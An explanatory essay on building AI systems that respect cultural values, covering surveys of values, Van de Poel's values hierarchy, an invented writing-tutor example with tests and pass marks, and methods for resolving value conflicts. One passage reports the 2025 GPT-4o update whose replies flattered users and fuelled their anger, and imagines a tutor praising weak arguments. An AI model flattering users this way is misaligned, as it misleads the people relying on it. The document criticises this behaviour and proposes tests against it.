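The homework company's difficulty is deciding which topic the pupil's essay belongs to, because the study's classification has at least three places for it: "views on student autonomy" under education, "attitudes toward discrimination and inequality" under law and rights, and "conflicts between traditional practices and modern life" under arts and traditions. An engineer who files the essay under education could start from different averages, and write different rules, than one who files it under law.

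The evidence is also thin where the company needs it most. Participants mainly chose questions about family, education, work and life choices, and less often chose questions about arts and traditions or religion. The reversal is between self-direction and conformity, rather than tradition. Conformity is close to tradition in Schwartz's circle, but a family can keep a procession going because they love it, without feeling pressure from the neighbours.

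The rankings were most alike when two participants came from the same culture and answered questions on the same topic. They differed more across cultures, and still more across topics, even within one culture. Answers about the procession may therefore be a fair guide to requests about other local customs but a poor guide to requests for career advice.

### Differences within and between countries

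Re3Culture gives little support for tailoring the assistant to each country, because demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as whole cultures did. On a six-point scale, the groups were 0.306 apart and the cultures were 0.354 apart. These distances are the differences in average score on each of Schwartz's ten values, averaged across the ten.

These figures probably exaggerate the importance of demographic groups somewhat, because averages for small groups vary more by chance. All four cultures are Asian, and three share a Confucian heritage, so adding Brazil or Nigeria might have widened the gap between cultures.

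A much larger survey supports a similar conclusion about attitudes to AI. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed answers that national teams in the International Social Survey Programme collected from roughly 42,000 adults in 29 countries between late 2022 and early 2026. About 60% worried that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half with an operation performed by a robot. Only 5 to 7% of the variation in these attitudes was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

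Countries still aren't interchangeable. By the usual formula for this kind of analysis, a share of 6% means that if 60% of people worry in a typical country, the figure will fall between 49% and 70% in about two-thirds of countries. For jobs, the actual figures ranged from 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. The remaining 93% or more includes noise, such as people who would answer differently next week, so not all of it is lasting disagreement.

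Attitudes also depended on the use. Americans worried more than average about jobs and driverless cars but were close to the average on robotic surgery. None of the three questions was about chatbots, education or culture, so the homework company can't learn from the survey what any country wants from it. These differences do add to the case against one setting per country. A setting that a teacher or a pupil can change would follow the variation more closely.

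### One's own view and the community's

One Singaporean participant in Re3Culture considered whether a person should stay out of the spotlight. Answering for the community, the participant put modesty and restraint in public first, but when answering personally, they put rewarding competence first and didn't choose modesty at all. A company would conclude that its assistant should encourage pupils to be modest if it asked only about the community, and the opposite if it asked only for personal views.

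Yao and colleagues found that the two perspectives resembled each other but differed across the dataset. The review process created part of the difference in the situated answers. Reviewers warned participants whose two sets of answers were highly similar in 60 to 80% of cases, and sent the work back above 80%, so someone who honestly agreed with her community about nearly everything would have had to find differences. The two perspectives also diverged in the portrait questionnaire, which that rule didn't cover, so the rule isn't the only cause of the gap.

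Reviewers could also send back a community answer if it represented "only a very small minority viewpoint". This rule keeps out careless stereotypes, but it may also remove the information a company most needs about a custom that few people follow.

Personal answers show what people endorse now, and answers about the community show shared expectations. Neither perspective is the correct one. Shared expectations matter to a pupil who has to read her essay aloud in the village school, but they can lag behind changes in what people privately think. If most villagers would be happy for women to carry the statue but each believes the others would object, a survey about the community would show support for a ban that most of them don't want.

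Asking a language model to play the respondents doesn't solve the problem. Yao and colleagues had models from several countries answer the same questions, sometimes with instructions to represent a culture or a person of a given age, gender and background. The instructions brought the questionnaire answers closer to those of real people, but didn't consistently do so for the open-ended questions. The simulated groups also varied less than the real ones. They matched people under 45 better than older people, and in almost every culture they were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves wanted.

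Some of the missing variety may be because the team ran the individual simulations on a setting that makes a model's output less random. The bias towards younger people and familiar expectations is harder to explain that way. A company that simulated the village would probably get the village's public position, as a young person might describe it.

### Why ratings of AI answers are no simple substitute

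The homework company could skip the questionnaires and have pupils or parents rate the assistant's replies. These ratings would be about real cases, but people often like a reply for reasons that have nothing to do with its values.

Yao and colleagues examined this in PRISM, whose participants had also chatted with language models, rated the replies and explained their preferences. They used a language model to label the reasons people gave in 775 of the conversations about values or controversial subjects, where agreement ought to matter most. People could give several reasons. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% accuracy and 17.4% good writing.

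The team sorted the pairs into four groups by how far apart the preferred and rejected replies were in values. From the closest pairs to the furthest apart, the share of people who mentioned values was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%. If values were driving the ratings without many people noticing, one might expect this share to increase with distance, but it rose at first and then fell.

Stated reasons don't fully explain people's preferences. A parent who shares a reply's outlook may simply call it helpful, so 11.4% is probably too low. But the company couldn't tell this parent from one who only liked the clear layout. A pupil using a homework assistant close to a deadline will probably give the highest rating to the reply that finishes the essay. Training on such ratings would teach the assistant to write essays for people, whatever the public thinks about independent thought. Rankings are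 more useful when the replies are equally good and differ mainly in the value at issue. A company that wants to use rankings to revise a written rule needs replies like these.

A choice alone doesn't show why someone made it. In Re3Culture, two Singaporeans considered whether neighbours should pressure one another to keep the air conditioning at 25°C during a heatwave. Both said the temperature should be a personal choice. One ranked freedom of choice first, while the other ranked informing people with facts first and using resources responsibly second.

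Two parents could agree that the assistant should help a pupil write an essay against a men-only rule, one because pupils should learn to argue and the other because the rule is unfair to women. If a classmate then asked for help with an essay defending the rule, the first parent would want the assistant to help him too, but the second might not. A company that had recorded only their answers about the first essay couldn't predict this disagreement.

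### The case against surveys, and for them

Some researchers have doubts about surveys as a method. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that used surveys of the public about AI. They also examined their own pilot survey of 282 participants in six countries for the same faults.

One complaint is that survey reports can create an illusion of representation. Fourteen of the papers claimed a representative sample but used the word "representative" inconsistently. A sample that matches the census can still describe a small group inaccurately. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which one agency put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another put it at 6%. There was no such discrepancy for the majority who identified as European.

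Researchers also put the same questions to people in very different cultures. In 11 of the papers, no author came from a country where the study took place, and 38 didn't report testing their materials before collecting data. The team's own pilot asked participants to write down a "story" about AI, and the team learned that in Japan the word could mean either a fact or a rumour. The team also ran the pilot only in English, even in Chile.

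The most serious criticism of surveys is that they give respondents little power. Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation puts them on the fourth of eight rungs, "consultation". Respondents don't choose the questions, usually never see the results, and can't object if the researchers misread their answers. If the homework company reports that 70% of the public supports its design, the procession families can't reply that the question misdescribed their custom.

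However, surveys reach people whom workshops miss. In the papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, the median sample was 607 people in the mainly quantitative studies and 12 in the qualitative ones, such as interviews and focus groups. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 30 members in a random sample of 607, but a random sample of 12 would more likely than not include none. Van Liemt and colleagues likewise defend surveys as a useful way to learn what whole populations think when no large-scale ethnographic research exists.

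Online survey panels leave out people without good internet access, and Re3Culture's entry requirement left out anyone unfamiliar with language models. A workshop can better reach a very small group, such as the procession families, because the organisers can invite them. Tahaei and colleagues don't reject surveys either, and they ask researchers whether large surveys can be combined with careful work in small, deliberately chosen groups. That combination suits the company best, because a survey can show how common a view is and interviews can show whether its questions covered the right thing.

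### What a survey has to ask

A survey meant to guide AI design has to say what the AI would be doing. Van Liemt and colleagues asked which parts of identity were important to culture and, separately, which were sensitive for AI to depict. Among those who named religion or tradition as important, 66% also marked it as sensitive, compared with only 42% among those who named the area where they live. An importance rating alone would not have shown this difference. They also asked what an AI system should do when it is unsure how to depict something cultural. The options included adding a disclaimer, offering several versions and declining, all of which engineers can build.

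Broad questions are easy to agree with. In Re3Culture's background questionnaire, more than 80% of respondents said it was at least somewhat necessary to align language models with culture. But three of the four possible answers counted as agreement, and respondents did not have to say what trade-offs they would accept for alignment or whose view of the culture it should follow.

The homework company could add four questions to its choice between sample replies, which should be equally accurate and well written.

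| Question | What the company would learn |
|---|---|
| Which reply should the assistant give this pupil first? | What the default behaviour should be |
| What was your main reason, and what would change your mind? | Which other requests the rule should cover |
| What if her classmate wants to defend the men-only rule? | Whether people are supporting independent thought or one side of the dispute |
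| What do you think most people in your community would choose? | Whether personal views differ from what people believe others expect |
| Should a teacher or the pupil be able to change this? | Whether to offer a setting |

The survey questions would also have to vary the details, because one case can't represent a whole topic. The pupil might be eleven instead of fifteen, or the custom might belong to a religious minority she isn't part of. The company can write one general rule if the answers stay the same, but it needs a rule about age if they change with hers.

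Asking everybody all of this would be expensive. Participants in Re3Culture had to complete at least 12 situated answers or spend three hours on them, and the survey firms charged from about $15 an hour per person in China to $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. At those rates, three hours each from a thousand people would cost between $45,000 and $86,000. The company could instead ask a thousand people only to choose among the replies in a few versions of the case, and pay fifty people, including some from families who keep the procession, to do the longer exercise. Those families should see the cases before anyone else. They might point out that women carry a second statue the next day, so every sample reply saying women have no part in the procession would need correcting.

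## From a value to norms and testable requirements

An engineer can't build a system just from a survey showing which reply most people would want the pupil to get. Somebody has to work out what that choice implies for thousands of other requests. *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (2026) notes that value-sensitive design itself has no concrete procedure for translating values into design requirements. Van de Poel proposed one in 2013, the values hierarchy, a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers can fill it in from either end. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) mentions a recent systematic review that found only two studies of how to get from abstract values to concrete requirements.

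### Conceptualisation: choosing a meaning

Designers who work down from a value first conceptualise it, defining what it is largely independently of context. Then they specify it by translating it into norms and requirements for a particular context. For example, they can compare meanings of privacy without knowing anything about hospitals, but to write requirements for a hospital's records they have to know who needs to open a file and when.

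Van de Poel uses an e-health app to show how much the requirements depend on the conception of privacy. If privacy means secrecy, other people should not know the patient's information, so the app should collect as little data as it can, store it anonymously where possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, patients must be able to decide what they share, with whom and for what purpose. The app may then hold a great deal of data, but it needs an interface where patients can give and withdraw permission, and a database that records their decisions. A third conception, contextual integrity, ties privacy to what people find appropriate in a given setting. Patients will usually let a doctor see their test results but would object if an employer did, so the developers have to find out such norms beforehand and build them into the app.

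Three developers could all truthfully advertise that their health apps respect privacy, even though the apps handle the same request differently. Suppose an employer offers staff a bonus for access to their blood-pressure readings. An app designed for control would let a patient accept. One designed for contextual integrity might be unable to send the readings to an employer, and one designed for secrecy might already have deleted them.

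The three-level diagram has no place for this choice. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of one of Van de Poel's lectures, therefore proposes a fourth level for it, between values and norms. Without this level, a reader of the finished diagram could mistake one team's idea of privacy for the only one.

### Specification: from hens' needs to square centimetres

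Van de Poel's main example of specification is the battery cage. Farmers adopted these cages to produce eggs cheaply, and critics objected that they ignored the welfare of the hens. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, understood welfare as meeting the needs that hens have in natural conditions. This understanding led to norms such as enough living space and a nest to lay eggs in. European regulators then turned the norm about space into numbers, in a directive that required at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a cage height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the cage's area. The directive, which the legal website Lexploria reproduces, applied to newly built cages from 1 January 1988.

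The legal minimum of 450 cm² per hen is less than the area of a sheet of A4 paper (624 cm²). Regulators could not have deduced that figure from "enough living space", and they could have chosen 600 without contradicting the norm or the value. At each step from value to requirement, people add information, such as how hens behave and what a bigger cage costs, and judge how much is enough. If regulators had defined welfare differently, for example by how the hen feels, they might have set a limit on signs of stress and let the farmer decide the size of the cage.

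*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) makes the same point about software. In its example, stakeholders specify privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Consent becomes a requirement that people opt in, and confidentiality becomes a requirement to use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. These three norms might be insufficient or irrelevant in another context. A right to erasure makes sense for a dating app, but not for a land register, which has to keep its records of ownership.

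### When a specification is adequate

A value can be specified in several defensible ways, but not every specification is defensible. Van de Poel tests a specification by asking whether meeting its requirements would count as an instance of respecting the value. A specification can fail because a norm is the wrong response to the value, as when a company "respects" a sacred custom by selling souvenirs of it. It can also fail because the set of norms is incomplete, even if each norm is right. In 1988, for example, a farmer could meet the rules on floor and height with a bare wire cage that had no nest. *European Union Legislation on the Welfare of Farm Animals* (Stevenson, 2012) reports that European Union law prohibited such "barren" cages only from 2012.

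Van de Poel has a similar complaint about the fairness metrics that computer scientists use. Fairness also includes a fair procedure, but a bank can equalise an error rate between two groups of applicants and still give rejected applicants no hearing.

Designers can look for such problems by working up the hierarchy and asking what each requirement is for. Van de Poel's hierarchy for biofuels, for example, requires that the crop be non-edible. The purpose is to avoid raising food prices, for the sake of justice among people alive today, which is part of sustainability. An engineer who saw only the requirement might take it for a safety rule and overlook that an inedible crop could also raise food prices if it took over wheat fields.

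Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four relations that "for the sake of" can describe. A lower element can be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle to it. If designers can't name any of these relations for a requirement, they should drop it or admit that it serves some other value.

The diagram also helps identify what people disagree about. Stakeholders may dispute whether a value is relevant to a design, how important it is, what it means or how to specify it. For example, a priest and a head teacher may both want an AI tutor to respect tradition but disagree about how it should reply. If they disagree because they understand respect differently, adjusting the requirements won't resolve the dispute.

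One listener at the Delft lecture asked whether a designer who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question is morally important but said that his approach doesn't cover it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven offer a partial remedy by separating the goal of an activity from what people gain by doing it together. A university could automate advice on choosing courses, but students who talk to a counsellor also get encouragement and sometimes discover new interests. A team that notices this can leave part of the activity to people.

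### A writing tutor for schools: choosing the conceptions

The following example and all its numbers are invented. The homework company decides to sell a version of its assistant to secondary schools as a writing tutor for pupils aged 11 to 16. Schools buy it to help pupils learn to write, so a finished essay matters less to them than to a pupil working alone at home. The company wants the tutor to respect tradition and encourage independent thought. It considers two conceptions of each value.

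| Value | Conception | How the tutor would handle the essay against the men-only procession |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Accurate knowledge of customs | Help with the criticism, and correct any mistakes about the procession |
| Tradition | Deference to customs | Suggest a topic that leaves the procession alone |
| Independent thought | Forming one's own reasons | Ask why the rule seems unfair, and help put the answers in order |
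| Independent thought | Originality | Point out which arguments are common, and press for a new one |

The company chooses accurate knowledge and forming one's own reasons over deference and originality. A deferential tutor would take sides in a dispute within the village, where some of the women who love the procession may want to carry the statue themselves. Originality doesn't suit a classmate who wants to defend the rule. If he has weighed his grandfather's reasons and found them good, he has thought for himself, even though his essay will contain nothing new.

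The survey portraits support one of these choices better than the other. The European Social Survey's newest portrait for independent thought is about developing one's own opinions, which fits the conception the company chose. But the portraits for tradition are about following customs, so many people who rated tradition as important may have wanted deference. The company can argue that the portraits describe how a person wants to live, and that a woman can follow every custom of her village without wanting software to shield those customs from other people's children. The survey doesn't establish this, so the company should publish its choice and test it by asking people to choose between sample replies.

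### Norms, requirements and pass marks

For tradition, the company writes two norms and three requirements.

| Norm | Design requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe customs so that the people who keep them recognise them | Replies contain no factual errors about a custom | 200 questions, ten on each of 20 customs; two people who keep the custom check the replies | 190 replies without an error, and at least eight of the ten for every custom |
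| Describe customs so that the people who keep them recognise them | Where the tutor lacks reliable information, the reply admits it and suggests whom to ask | 100 questions about imaginary or very local customs | No made-up details in 98 replies, and a suggestion in 90 |
| Judge all customs by the same standard | Pupils get the same kind of help whichever community keeps the custom | 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the custom, one from a majority and one from a minority | The same kind of help in 190 pairs |

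The suggestion about whom to ask comes from thinking about the activity as well as its goal. Customs pass from one generation to the next partly because children ask about them. If the tutor answered every question about the statue, a boy might never hear his grandfather's version.

Independent thought gets two norms and four requirements, including the one about arguments for at least two positions from the start of the example.

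| Norm | Design requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the judgement to the pupil | If the pupil has taken no position yet, the first reply gives arguments for at least two and picks none | 200 requests that state no position | 190 replies |
| Leave the judgement to the pupil | Pupils get equally good help with essays for and against a custom | 100 pairs of opposing requests; teachers score the replies from 1 to 5 | Average scores for the two sides no more than 0.2 apart |
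| Have pupils work out their own reasons | If the pupil has taken a position, the tutor asks for reasons before offering any, and asks at most two questions before it helps | 200 short conversations that begin with a position | 190 conversations |
| Have pupils work out their own reasons | Pupils can explain their essays without the tutor | 400 pupils, a random half of whom use the tutor, explain an essay aloud; teachers who don't know who used it score them from 1 to 5 | Average for tutor users at most 0.2 below the others |

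The number of test cases matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose a tutor breaks a rule in one reply out of ten, and the pass mark is 95%. The tutor would pass a test of 20 requests about 39% of the time, but a test of 200 requests less than 1% of the time.

Choosing the percentage is itself a value judgement. If the tutor describes customs in 100,000 replies a year and 95% are free of errors, the other 5,000 contain errors. The company might accept that error rate for the date of a harvest fair but not for a funeral rite.

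*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) separates values that a design should respect from values that it should promote, which helps in deciding how to treat a pass mark. Respected values usually lead to constraints, and the company rejects any version that fails one. Promoted values usually lead to criteria that a design should meet as far as possible. In the tutor, the requirements for tradition are constraints. The score for explaining an essay aloud is partly a constraint, since the tutor must not leave pupils worse off, but above that minimum the company should prefer the version with the highest score.

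That test is also the only one of the seven that measures what happens to pupils. The others measure replies, which are easier to check but further from what the company cares about. A participant in the Delft lecture warned that things that are easy to measure are not necessarily valuable. For example, a tutor could pass the other six tests while pupils learned to type any two reasons to get the help they wanted.

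The company adds one governance requirement. It pays at least five people who keep a custom, including women and men and more than one generation, to review the tutor's description of it and 50 real replies with pupils' names removed. They do this before the custom enters the test set and once a year afterwards. The company corrects errors within 30 days and publishes any objection it rejects, with its reasons. An auditor can check the records. No automatic test could replace these reviewers, because a description can get every detail right and still omit the purpose of the day. The reviewers may object to descriptions of the custom but not to pupils' arguments. Otherwise they could object to every critical essay, and the company would be back to deference.

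Tracing each requirement back to the value it serves exposes weak requirements. Suppose an engineer proposes that every essay critical of a custom should end with a sentence on the custom's importance to the community. He says this serves tradition, but only deference would justify it, so the company rejects the proposal. The limit of two questions passes this check because it supports independent thought indirectly, as endless questions could drive pupils to a rival chatbot.

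Some requirements will still conflict. For example, if a pupil's main reason rests on a mistake about the procession, correcting it at once serves accuracy but may interrupt her reasoning. The company may be able to deal with this conflict by specifying one of the norms differently, though there are other ways.

### Wildfire risk in Los Angeles

A recent American project turned real findings from residents into requirements. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) studied a proposed smartphone app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs of its exterior, satellite images, weather records and other data. The study followed the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles County, which destroyed more than 16,000 structures. The team wanted residents' views before anyone trained a model, while basic decisions about data were still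 open, so participants saw only sketches of eight screens, with a made-up score of 72 out of 100, plus or minus 10.

Seven residents attended a 90-minute online town hall in December 2025 and completed the survey during it. Another 23 watched a recording and answered by mid-March 2026. The team had encouraged people from Altadena, Pasadena and Pacific Palisades to take part, but only three of the 30 lived in Pasadena and none lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades. More than four in five had never had to evacuate because of a wildfire or suffered damage from one.

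The team went from answers to requirements in five steps:

1. Find related patterns in the survey answers and the discussion.
2. Group them into a "value dimension".
3. Summarise the evidence for that dimension as a short finding.
4. Translate the finding into one or more design requirements.
5. Write down what may go wrong if the developers ignore them.

This produced nine dimensions, including fairness across neighbourhoods, residents' authority over their own property, and privacy boundaries. The privacy row starts with the finding that 18 of the 28 people who answered the question (64.3%) were concerned about privacy or data security. One person wrote that they feared the app's makers would sell the information to insurers. The requirements are for developers to explain before any upload how the app will use, store and delete photographs, to let residents view and permanently delete them,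 and to share nothing with third parties without separate, explicit consent. According to the row, residents may not upload photographs and may lose trust if developers ignore these requirements.

The table lets a resident trace a requirement back to something a participant said, and its last column has no counterpart in Van de Poel's diagram. But the team skipped the conceptualisation, and its requirements mostly treat privacy as control. Had the team thought of privacy as secrecy, it might have asked whether the photographs need to leave the phone at all. The warnings are also mainly about trust and willingness to use the app. In the table, the reason for letting residents delete their photographs is close to "so that they will upload them", but privacy would matter even if residents uploaded everything without hesitation.

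Several of the nine dimensions, such as guidance on taking photographs, are about usability more than values. The requirements also have no pass marks, so a developer could follow the sensible instruction to "evaluate the tool across different neighborhoods", find large differences and still release the app.

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that they had no model or working app, so nobody knows whether the requirements would improve understanding or trust, or whether engineers can meet them all. They wrote the requirements themselves and plan to refine them with residents. Three-quarters of participants rated the tool as somewhat or very fair across neighbourhoods, but they could judge it only as an idea. The people who lost homes in Altadena and Pacific Palisades may want something different from the tool, and the team plans to ask them next.

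### What changes when the system learns

A machine learning system may meet a requirement when first tested and fail it later, whereas a hen cage's measurements should stay the same. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate this with an imaginary tax office that wants an unbiased algorithm to pick out returns for closer inspection. In a conventional design, the engineers would leave out ethnicity, and also postcodes, because these can stand in for ethnicity. A learning system can still become biased if its training cases are unrepresentative or if it learns from the decisions of biased inspectors. Even without these faults, its results may come to match a biased rule that nobody wrote.

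Such a bias is emergent, since nobody intended or foresaw it, and opaque, since people may not find it by inspecting the system. It can cause a system to lose values that its designers built into it, which Umbrello and van de Poel call "disembodying" those values. They suggest that the tax office could train the algorithm for fairness as well as for catching fraud, or avoid some learning techniques altogether.

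They change the method in three ways. First, they use seven published principles on AI for social good, such as testing a system in small steps before wide release, as ready-made norms in the middle of the hierarchy. Second, they distinguish values the system should promote from values it should respect. Third, they extend the design process to cover the system's whole life. The four phases are analysing the context, identifying values, formulating requirements and building prototypes. Prototyping continues after release, and if the system develops in an undesirable way, the designers repeat the process.

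Umbrello and van de Poel discuss a German app from 2020 that collected health data to track the spread of COVID-19. Engineers could protect privacy by technical means, such as replacing names with codes. But critics of tracing apps also feared that users would feel safe and keep less distance from others, and inspecting the software could not show whether they would. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend trials of increasing size, as with new drugs. The writing tutor could likewise start in one class, then one school, before the company offers it to a whole region.

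The writing tutor differs from the tax algorithm because a language model typically stays the same between updates, whereas Umbrello and van de Poel had in mind systems that keep learning from their surroundings. The danger for the company is that its supplier replaces the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version's responses were geared towards pleasing users in ways OpenAI had not intended, including by validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The software developer Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already had five major updates since its launch.

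A tutor built on such an update would probably still have passed most of the company's tests. It would have asked for the pupil's reasons, as required, and then called them excellent. The company would need a further requirement, for example that the tutor points out the weakness in a plainly bad argument, and would need to rerun every test whenever the model changes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists similar remedies, including more testing by users before release and a wider set of evaluations.

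A retrained model still needs to be retested, even if the training data hasn't changed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) trained models on the same human preference data with different algorithms, and the models expressed different values.

Requirements can also go out of date while the model stays the same. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, points out that stakeholders' goals and values change, so a system that once matched them may stop matching them. Van de Poel distinguishes several forms of value change. A new value may emerge, an old one may become relevant to a product or more important, and people may change how they conceive of a value or specify it. Google's camera glasses led people to care about privacy in the space around them, because the glasses felt intrusive even when they weren't recording. If the village lets women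 carry the statue next year, the tutor's description will be wrong, though neither the software nor the value of tradition has changed. The yearly review by people who keep the custom should catch this, but it may take up to a year.

### Proposals since 2021

Later work mostly addresses gaps in the hierarchy. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues at a Dutch research organisation object that the hierarchy gives little practical guidance on getting its content from stakeholders and doesn't show how values affect one another over time. They developed workshops around an app that predicts flare-ups of a chronic lung disease and advises patients how to respond. Sending people to the doctor too readily burdens the health service, but waiting too long harms patients. The team therefore wants to define an acceptable range of behaviour rather than fixed requirements,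 and to let the app regulate itself within that range using feedback. The writing tutor's limit of two questions could become such a range, with more questions for a pupil who has a week left than for one with an hour. The evidence for the workshops is slight so far, since the pilot for identifying values had three participants, all from the team's own institute.

Other researchers want software to check the requirements. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) represents values as goals alongside a system's ordinary functions and turns them into structured rules covering social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. Before anyone builds the system, a program can check whether the rules are well formed and whether any of them conflict. The researchers showed that this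 is feasible for a network of medical body sensors. For the tutor, such a check could reveal that "correct errors at once" and "let the pupil give her reasons first" sometimes apply to the same message. But it could not detect that the company had chosen the wrong conception of tradition, because a set of rules for deference can be consistent.

*Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) criticises value-sensitive design for leaving values largely qualitative and for concentrating on the time before release. The second criticism applies less to the version Umbrello and van de Poel proposed in 2021. The paper sets out five requirements for systems in which stakeholders' values are central: designers should capture the diversity of values, make each value explicit and traceable, support negotiation over trade-offs, evaluate how the system behaves,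 and keep adapting it. The writing tutor meets some of these, since each test traces back to a value and one test involves observing pupils. It does worse on the paper's demand that stakeholders define what the values mean, because the company chose both conceptions. Herrmann and colleagues have not yet tried the five requirements on a real system, and each requirement would itself need to be made more specific.

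A company could also use a language model to fill in the hierarchy, since a model can produce fifty plausible requirements in a minute, but Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) conclude in *Are We Aligned?* that relying on models for this work without human oversight is risky. They had 23 language models select important values for responsible AI, rate them in specific contexts, resolve trade-offs between them, and then prioritise software requirements that embodied them. The models' priorities among the requirements did not consistently match the values they had endorsed in the earlier tasks. The homework company could still use a model to suggest test questions or requirements that its staff have overlooked, provided that somebody checks which value or norm each suggestion serves.

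## Choosing a design when values conflict

Sound requirements can still leave the homework company without an obvious design, because the version of the writing tutor that does most for tradition may not be the one that does most for independent thought. Van de Poel and his co-author Royakkers defined this situation in 2011. A designer faces a value conflict when three conditions hold:

1. The designer has to choose between at least two options, and at least two values are relevant to the choice.
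2. At least two of those values pick different options as best.
3. No value trumps all the others. One value trumps another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other.

If both values favoured the same tutor, the company would build that one. If tradition always took priority over independent thought, the company could rank the tutors by tradition and use independent thought only to break ties.

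A designer can face a conflict between values without disagreeing with anyone. Van de Poel gives the example of a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy but is harder to fit with airbags. A different problem arises when a drivers' club and an environmental group disagree about sustainability itself, for example about what it means. Giving sustainability more weight won't settle that disagreement.

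*How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) suggests that designers who worked with one value at a time gained focus but may have missed conflicts with other values until late. For example, an engineer who spends a month improving the tutor's accuracy about customs may not notice that its replies have become so complete that pupils have nothing left to work out.

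### Do tradition and independent thought have to conflict?

Tradition and self-direction lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values, but a person can choose a tradition for her own reasons. For example, a girl acts on both values if she asks her grandfather why the village carries the statue, thinks about his answer and then joins the procession.

*On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) defines value conflict formally. An action taken in a particular state of the world can raise a value, lower it or leave it unchanged. Two values conflict for that action and state if one rises and the other falls. They conflict *inherently* only if, for every action in every state, they move in opposite directions or both stay the same. In the paper's example, buying a flimsy $100 table instead of a sturdy $200 one raises frugality and lowers quality, but a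 half-price sale on the sturdy table removes the conflict.

By this definition one counterexample is enough, and the girl's case is one. But counterexamples are easy to find. A tutor that helps with a physics essay raises independent thought and leaves tradition unchanged, so even if tradition means deference, it wouldn't conflict inherently with independent thought. The definition also doesn't account for how much a design raises each value. Two tutors could each raise both values, and the company would still face a value conflict if one did more for tradition and the other more for independent thought. So the company has reason to look for designs that serve both values, but no guarantee that one of them will be best on both.

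### Three tutors

The three designs below and their scores are invented to show how the methods work. Each design gets a score from 1 to 5 on each value, using the conceptions the company has already chosen: accurate knowledge of customs and forming one's own reasons.

| Design | How it handles an essay about a custom | Tradition | Independent thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives a full account of the custom, then drafts the essay | 5 | 1 |
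| B | Asks questions only, and leaves mistakes about the custom alone | 2 | 5 |
| C | Gives a short account, asks up to two questions, then helps | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the company gives tradition a weight of 3 and independent thought a weight of 2. A's total is 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17, B's is 16 and C's is 18, so C scores highest.

Suppose a second reviewer gives C's short account a 3 out of 5 for tradition rather than a 4. Both reviewers still rank A first on tradition, C second and B last, and their scores for independent thought are the same. But the one-point difference lowers C's total to 15, which moves it from first place to last, and A wins.

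The weights matter as much as the scores. With the original scores, C wins only if tradition has between half and two-thirds of the total weight. B wins below half, and A wins above two-thirds. If C scores 3 on both values, no weights can make it win, because tradition would need less than half the weight for C to beat A and more than two-thirds for C to beat B. Yet neither A nor B is better than C on both values, and a school might reasonably prefer C for being adequate on both, which a weighted sum can't represent.

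### Why rankings are not enough

Using only rankings to avoid the arbitrary numbers does not work in general. The reason is a result the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 about procedures that combine voters' rankings of several options into one group ranking. With at least two voters and three options, no such procedure can satisfy five modest conditions at once. Later writers, including Franssen in 2005, applied the result to engineering by replacing voters with design criteria. Values are such criteria, and each one gives a ranking of the designs.

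| Arrow's condition | What it requires when values rank designs |
|---|---|
| Collective rationality | The overall ranking covers every design and is consistent: if A is above B and B above C, then A is above C |
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works however each value ranks the designs |
| Pareto principle | If every value ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B doesn't depend on whether C is also on the list |
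| No dictator | No single value settles the overall ranking by itself |

Majority voting can fail the first condition. Suppose we add privacy as a third value and compare three other designs, P, Q and R. From best to worst, they rank P, Q, R on tradition; Q, R, P on independent thought; and R, P, Q on privacy. P ranks above Q on two of the three values, Q above R on two, and R above P on two, so the majority preferences form a cycle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes the same kind of cycle among human voters whose preferences a developer wants to combine.

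Some of the theorem's conditions can be challenged in design. The Pareto principle assumes that more of each value is always better. But a company might want its tutor to sound confident only if its facts are reliable, so extra confidence would make an unreliable tutor worse. An engineer choosing among three particular tutors also doesn't need a procedure that works for every possible ranking, and she may still be able to solve her own case. The theorem rules out a general procedure that she could apply to any set of designs knowing only how each value ranks them.

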